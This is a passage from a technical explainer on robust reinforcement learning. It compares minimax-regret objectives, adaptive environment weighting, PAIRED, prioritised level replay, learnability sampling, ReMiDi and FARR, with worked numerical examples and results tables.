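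Objectives based on return can still sacrifice a rare environment. In the family from the section on rare environments, suppose that 999 of 1,000 equally likely environments are common. A policy that never tries the risky action earns 50 points in every environment. Trying it once lowers the return to 49.625 in the common environments and raises it to 100 in the rare one. The common environments then have the lowest returns, so an objective that maximises the lowest returns rules out the trial.

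| Training objective | Probability that the optimal policy makes the trial | Its worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0 | 50 |
| Worst-case return | 0 | 50 |
| Mean return over the worst tenth | 0 | 50 |
| Mean regret over the worst tenth | 99.3% | 0.37 |
| Worst-case regret | 99.3% | 0.37 |

Training for worst-case return can even give worse results than training for the average. In a family of 100 such environments, the policy trained with domain randomisation makes the trial and has almost no regret, while the policy with the best worst-case return still skips it.

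Using mean regret over the worst share of environments works only if that share is small enough. Over the worst fifth of the 1,000 environments, mean regret is 0.25 for skipping the trial and 0.375 for making it, so the optimal policy skips it again.

### The hardest weighting

Reinforcement learning is good at maximising averages, and for a finite family there is a way to turn the worst case into an average. Write $R_m(\pi)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$, and let the weights $w_m$ be non-negative and add up to 1. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite too, the minimax theorem gives

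$$\min_{\pi}\max_{m}R_m(\pi)\;=\;\max_{w}\min_{\pi}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m R_m(\pi).$$

The left side is the smallest possible worst-case regret. On the right, an opponent first chooses the weights, and we then choose the policy that minimises the weighted average regret. The *hardest weighting* is the choice of weights that makes this minimum as large as possible.

A weighted average can't exceed the largest regret, so the right side is never larger than the left. For the two to be equal, the policies must include random mixtures, which draw one of several policies at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. The regret of a mixture is the average of the regrets of its parts, weighted by how often it draws each. This makes the problem a two-player game of the kind covered by the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928.

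As with equal weights, minimising weighted regret is the same as maximising weighted return. A policy with the smallest worst-case regret therefore also maximises an average return, but with different weights. An engineer can keep the training procedure and change only how often it samples each environment.

The example confirms the theorem. If the rare environment has weight $w$, the average regret is $50w$ without the trial and $0.375(1-w)$ with it. The smaller of the two is largest at $w=0.744\%$, where both are 0.372. This equals the smallest possible worst-case regret, which a policy reaches by making the trial with probability 99.3%.

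With 1,000 equally likely environments, each has a weight of 0.1%, so training would have to draw the rare one about 7.4 times as often.

The hardest weighting doesn't always determine the policy. At a weight of 0.744%, making the trial and skipping it have the same average, so training could produce either. Raising the weight to 0.75% fixes this, because the optimal policy then always makes the trial, with a worst-case regret of 0.375. Changing the weights doesn't help with the ten doors, because only a random choice among all ten keeps the worst-case regret at its minimum of 88.2. Equal weights make every door equally good, and any other weights favour particular doors. An algorithm that only adjusts weights may therefore have to keep several policies and draw one at random for each episode.

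### Adjusting the weights during training

The hardest weighting is rarely known in advance, but an algorithm can approach it by repeatedly raising the weight of environments where the policy has high regret. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, use this idea to train one policy for several tasks:

1. Start with equal weights.
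2. Draw tasks according to the weights and run the policy.
3. For each task, calculate the gap between a target return and the policy's mean return, and divide it by the gap of a policy that acts at random.
4. Raise the weights of tasks with large gaps, but keep every weight above a fixed minimum.
5. Update the policy on the new episodes and go back to step 2.

If the target is the best possible return, the gap in step 3 is the regret, scaled so that random behaviour has a regret of 1. Apart from the minimum, the weights move towards values proportional to $e^{\eta g_i}$, where $g_i$ is the gap for task $i$ and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights respond to the gaps. With gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 and $\eta=5$, the third task gets 86% of the episodes and the others get 7% each. A very large $\eta$ would give the third task nearly all the episodes, leaving too few to measure the other gaps.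 The algorithm might then improve one task at a time while neglecting the rest.

In the family of 1,000, an idealised version of this procedure would start with a policy that skips the trial. Regret is then high in the rare environment, so the weight of that environment rises. Once the weight passes 0.744%, the best policy makes the trial. Regret is then higher in the common environments, and the weight of the rare one drifts down until the policy skips the trial again. Over many rounds, about 99.3% of the policies make the trial. A random draw from all these policies is close to the minimax solution, but the last policy may skip the trial.

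The targets are a weak point. Corrado and colleagues normally use the highest return observed so far, which is too low if the policy is stuck. For tasks with a definition of success, they start with the highest return the reward rules allow and switch to the highest observed return once the success rate passes a threshold such as 50%. This avoids the underestimate that affected ACCEL in Keys and Chests, a maze game described in the section on rare environments. However, a task that no policy can complete would keep its unreachable target, so training would continue to spend time on it.

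Corrado and colleagues prove that after T rounds the worst gap is within a constant times $1/\sqrt T$ of the smallest possible. They assume that the policy's total weighted gap over those rounds is at most a constant times $\sqrt T$ larger than the best fixed policy's. Gradient descent meets this condition for convex problems, but neural network training is not convex.

On MetaWorld, a benchmark of robot arm tasks, they report faster learning and a higher return on the worst task than with other ways of choosing tasks. Their policy receives the task's identity as an input. A policy for a robot with unknown friction has no such input, so its regret may stay above zero in some environments even with perfect training.

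Measuring every gap also becomes impossible if the family is infinite. Predictive task sampling estimates difficulty instead:

1. Draw a large set of candidate environments.
2. Use the results of recent runs to predict how badly the current policy will do in each.
3. Train in the candidates with the worst predictions.
4. Add the new results to the record and repeat.

To train on the worst 10 of 100 environments, EPOpt runs episodes in all 100, whereas this method needs to run them in only 10. How well it works depends on whether its predictions stay accurate as the policy changes.

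### PAIRED: three agents

Another approach to a large family of environments is to train a program that builds difficult ones. Dennis and colleagues do this in PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which trains three agents together. The *protagonist* is the policy the engineer wants, the *antagonist* is a second policy for the same task, and the *adversary* builds the environments.

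1. The adversary builds an environment, for example by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks in a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts.
3. The algorithm estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's mean return from the antagonist's best return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.
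5. It repeats these steps with a new environment.

If the goal is unreachable, both policies fail and the difference between their rewards is zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building such a maze. If faster solutions receive more reward, the adversary's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore become harder as the protagonist improves.

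Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and if the adversary and antagonist also can't gain by changing theirs together. Without the second condition, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

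They compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with an adversary that simply lowers the protagonist's return. The policies could see only a small area in front of them and had memory. The table shows success rates in the two hardest hand-designed mazes, from ten attempts by each of five trained policies:

| Test maze | Domain randomisation | Adversary that lowers return | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
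| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Domain randomisation scattered the blocks at random, which rarely produces corridors, so its policies had little practice in maze-like layouts. Its policies did about as well as PAIRED's when the test also consisted of scattered blocks. The experiment therefore supports training on structured environments, but results on two hand-designed mazes don't measure worst-case regret, and PAIRED still failed in most attempts.

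### A counterexample to domain randomisation

Dennis and colleagues also give an example in which maximising the average picks the wrong policy under every weighting. The example has six policies and five environments, and a return of 75 or more counts as success.

| Policy | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Env. 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
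| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Policy A always succeeds, but policies B to F have higher average returns. No weighting of the environments gives A the highest average, because the mean return of B to F is 80 in each environment, so at least one of them averages 80 or more under any weights.

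This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which allows random mixtures of policies. A has the smallest worst-case regret of the six policies, 25, but a policy that picks one of B to F at random for each episode has an expected regret of only 20 in every environment. The lowest average regret under equal weights is also 20, as the theorem requires.

The random mixture fails in one in five episodes, whereas A never fails. An engineer who cares most about success should therefore change the reward rather than the weights. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, A averages 1 and the others average 0.8, so domain randomisation also chooses A.

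### Replaying environments with high regret

According to Rutherford and colleagues, methods that generate environments at random and keep the useful ones have overtaken methods that train a generator. In robust prioritised level replay (robust PLR), a buffer stores the environments with the highest estimated regret:

1. In about half of the rounds, generate random environments and run the policy in them without updating it.
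2. Estimate the regret in each, and store those that score higher than the lowest entries in the buffer.
3. In the other rounds, draw environments from the buffer, favouring high scores and environments that have gone unused for a long time.
4. Update the policy on these environments and recalculate their scores.

Standard PLR also updates the policy in step 1. The robust version trains only on selected environments, so it runs about two episodes for each one it learns from. ACCEL also makes small random changes, such as moving walls, to high-scoring environments and stores the results that score well. In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, these methods could usually handle rarer distinguishing mazes than domain randomisation could.

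These methods depend on estimates of regret. Rutherford and colleagues tested the two common scores, Maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles using a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 environments in which the policy's success rate ranged evenly from 0 to 100%. Regret in this task is closely tied to the failure rate, so a score that measured regret should have fallen as the success rate rose. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly. Positive value loss was weakly related to what they call learnability, but it varied so much that many environments the policy had mastered still scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its return accurately, which distorts both scores.

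As a result, the buffers filled up with environments that offered little to learn. Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time. The table shows averages over training, with each method's own policy:

| Environments | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer | 84–85% | 0.01–0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer | 94–97% | 0.01 |
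| Random draws | 69% | 0.01 |
| Selected for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The last row comes from their own method, *sampling for learnability*. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Every 50 updates, draw 5,000 random environments and measure the policy's success rate in each.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the highest learnability.
3. Until the next selection, train half on these and half on new random environments.

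The learnability score multiplies the room for improvement, $1-p$, by the chance $p$ of a success to learn from. If the policy always fails in a solvable environment, regret is at its maximum but learnability is zero. The method does not select such an environment until training on others leads to an occasional success there.

On 10,000 random solvable environments with one robot, all methods, including domain randomisation, had similar average success rates. Sampling for learnability did clearly better when each method was scored on the environments where its policies did worst. A version that selected only from solvable environments, using their exact failure rates, did about as well. This suggests that regret is a good objective when the algorithm can measure it.

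With four robots, PLR and ACCEL didn't outperform domain randomisation, while sampling for learnability outperformed all three. Rutherford and colleagues tuned the basic learning settings for domain randomisation and reused them for the other methods, so the comparison was fair to the baseline. The learnability score only works for tasks that end in success or failure and contain no randomness, which excludes many robot tasks.

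### When the largest regret cannot fall

Exact regret also has a problem, which Beukman and colleagues call *regret stagnation*. They describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. Reaching it earns 1 point, and choosing the wrong arm loses 1. A policy can do no better than guess, which gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze.

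Suppose the family also contains ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0. A policy that fails in all the ordinary mazes has a regret of at most 0.9 in each, so its worst-case regret is still 1, the smallest possible. Training therefore keeps selecting the two T-mazes, and the policy may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

Their remedy minimises regret in stages:

1. Train on the environments with the highest regret until the worst-case regret stops falling.
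2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur there.
3. Remove those environments, and train on the highest regret among the rest, changing only behaviour that is not yet fixed.
4. Repeat until no environments are left, or for a set number of rounds.

Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each stage reaches an equilibrium, the worst-case regret over the whole family of environments stays at its minimum. The largest regret among the remaining environments never rises from one stage to the next, and can usually fall.

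They tested the method, ReMiDi, on four simulated robots. In some environments, the robot had to walk while disturbances changed the effect of its motor commands. In others, it had to guess an action that it had no way of knowing, for a large reward or penalty. The table shows mean returns for walking without disturbances, over ten training runs:

| Robot | Robust PLR with exact regret | ReMiDi |
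|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

PLR trained mainly on the guessing task and hardly learned to walk. The comparison doesn't include domain randomisation, which would have kept drawing both kinds of environment and so wouldn't have stagnated in this way. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and note that it hasn't been serious in many earlier benchmarks.

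The remedy also requires knowing which histories can occur in which environments. For a robot with noisy sensors, almost any history may be possible in every environment. Holding the behaviour fixed once the first stage ends would then fix the whole policy, and later stages could not improve it.

### Excluding environments that are too hard

Lanier and colleagues keep worst-case return as the objective but restrict it to *feasible* environments, those where some policy can earn at least a chosen return $\lambda$. Their method, FARR (Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning), lets an adversary choose any environment but gives it a large penalty for an infeasible one. The algorithm keeps a growing list of policies and a growing list of environments:

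1. Train a specialist for each environment on the list, and mark the environment infeasible if the specialist earns less than $\lambda$.
2. Run every policy in every environment and enter the returns in a table, replacing the entries for infeasible environments with the adversary's penalty.
3. Treat the table as a game and calculate the best random mixture for each side.
4. Train a new policy against the adversary's mixture and add it to the list.
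5. Add some random environments (three per round in the experiments) and go back to step 1.

In one test, a robot searches for a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. It loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, and loses 15 points if it enters the lava, which ends the episode. Most of the possible goal positions are in the lava, where the robot can't succeed. With domain randomisation, the robot learned to jump straight into the lava, because this loses fewer points than a fruitless search of 20 steps. Training against an adversary that minimises return led to the same behaviour. Regret-based training did better, but its worst return over feasible goals was still below FARR's.

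They also tested the methods on three simulated walking robots pushed by random forces, with three values of $\lambda$ for each. FARR had the best worst-case return over the feasible environments in most of these tests, though domain randomisation or regret-based training sometimes did about as well. The comparison favours FARR, because the test measures what FARR optimises. Regret-based training has a different goal and could do better on worst-case regret.

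The method takes a lot of computation. For the evaluation alone, Lanier and colleagues trained seven specialists in each of 121 environments, or 847 for each robot, to find out which environments were feasible. The threshold also doesn't prevent the policy from sacrificing a rare environment. In the family of 1,000, every environment is feasible if $\lambda$ is 50, and the policy with the best worst-case return skips the trial. If $\lambda$ is 60, only the rare environment is feasible, so the policy takes the risky action at every step and has a regret of 37.5 in each common environment.

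### What the convergence proofs cover

The minimax theorem assumes that the policy can be any random mixture, but a neural network may be unable to represent the required mixture. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. A network's smallest possible worst-case regret may therefore be higher than its smallest possible average regret under the hardest weighting, and gradient training may not reach it.

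Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove a weaker result that does apply to neural networks. Their algorithm stores a fixed, finite set of environments and a weight for each:

1. Draw environments according to the weights, and take a small gradient step that improves the policy.
2. Estimate the regret in every stored environment.
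3. Take a larger gradient step that shifts weight towards environments with high regret.
4. Adjust the weights so that they add up to 1 and none falls below a fixed minimum, and go back to step 1.

The objective also includes a term, with strength $\alpha$, that rewards spreading the weight over many environments. This keeps the weights from jumping to a single environment and makes convergence provable. The term distorts the worst-case regret by at most $\alpha\log N$ for N environments. With 1,000 environments and $\alpha=0.01$, that is about 0.07 on a scale where the highest regret is 1.

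The proof guarantees that training will at some point produce a network for which small changes can reduce the objective only very slowly. That network could still be far from the best one, and it may not be the last one that training produces. Halving the tolerance can multiply the required number of steps by 16.

Monette and colleagues depart from these assumptions in practice. They usually replace low-scoring environments during training, and in two of their three test domains they use a version of learnability, for which the proof doesn't hold. In the third, a maze game where they could calculate regret exactly, training on regret gave better results in the worst environments than domain randomisation, PLR or sampling for learnability.

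In their 2022 paper on linear systems with noisy observations, Hu and colleagues assume that robust adversarial training returns a policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the simulators, and that the real system is one of them. They construct a learning algorithm whose regret is bounded in every simulator. The trained policy's worst-case regret can't be larger than this algorithm's, so the same bound limits its sim-to-real gap.

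Their bound grows roughly with the square root of the episode length and depends on the complexity of the family. It doesn't contain the factor M from Lemma 1, or the division by the share of simulators close to the real one that made Chen and colleagues' bound for infinite families so large. When training minimises the largest regret, the probability of drawing a particular system doesn't matter. This is a clear theoretical advantage over domain randomisation, but it applies only to linear systems and to an exact solution that a practical algorithm may not find.

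### The price in average return

A policy that minimises worst-case regret usually has a lower average return than the optimal policy under domain randomisation. If its worst-case regret is V, its mean regret is at most V however the environments are weighted, so its average return is at most V below the best possible.

In the family of 1,000, the policy that makes the trial with probability 99.3% has a mean regret of 0.372, compared with 0.05 for the policy that never makes it. The first policy scores 0.32 points less per episode on average, out of about 50, but reduces worst-case regret from 50 to 0.37. The tradeoff is worse for the robot on three floors, where replacing policy Z with policy X lowers the average score by 2 points and reduces worst-case regret only from 10 to 8.

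With the ten doors, V is 88.2, so the limit is almost uninformative, but the actual loss in average return is zero because every policy has the same average. The loss also depends on how common each environment is in real use. If the rare environment makes up more than 0.744% of the places where the robot will work, making the trial raises the average return across those places.

These calculations assume exact optimisation. In practice, a network trained mostly on difficult environments might perform worse in ordinary ones. Rutherford and colleagues checked for this by testing their policies in environments with at most half the usual number of obstacles. Sampling for learnability still beat domain randomisation in the robot navigation task, and all methods performed about equally well in the maze game. Many of these methods also keep some random environments in training, which limits the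 problem.
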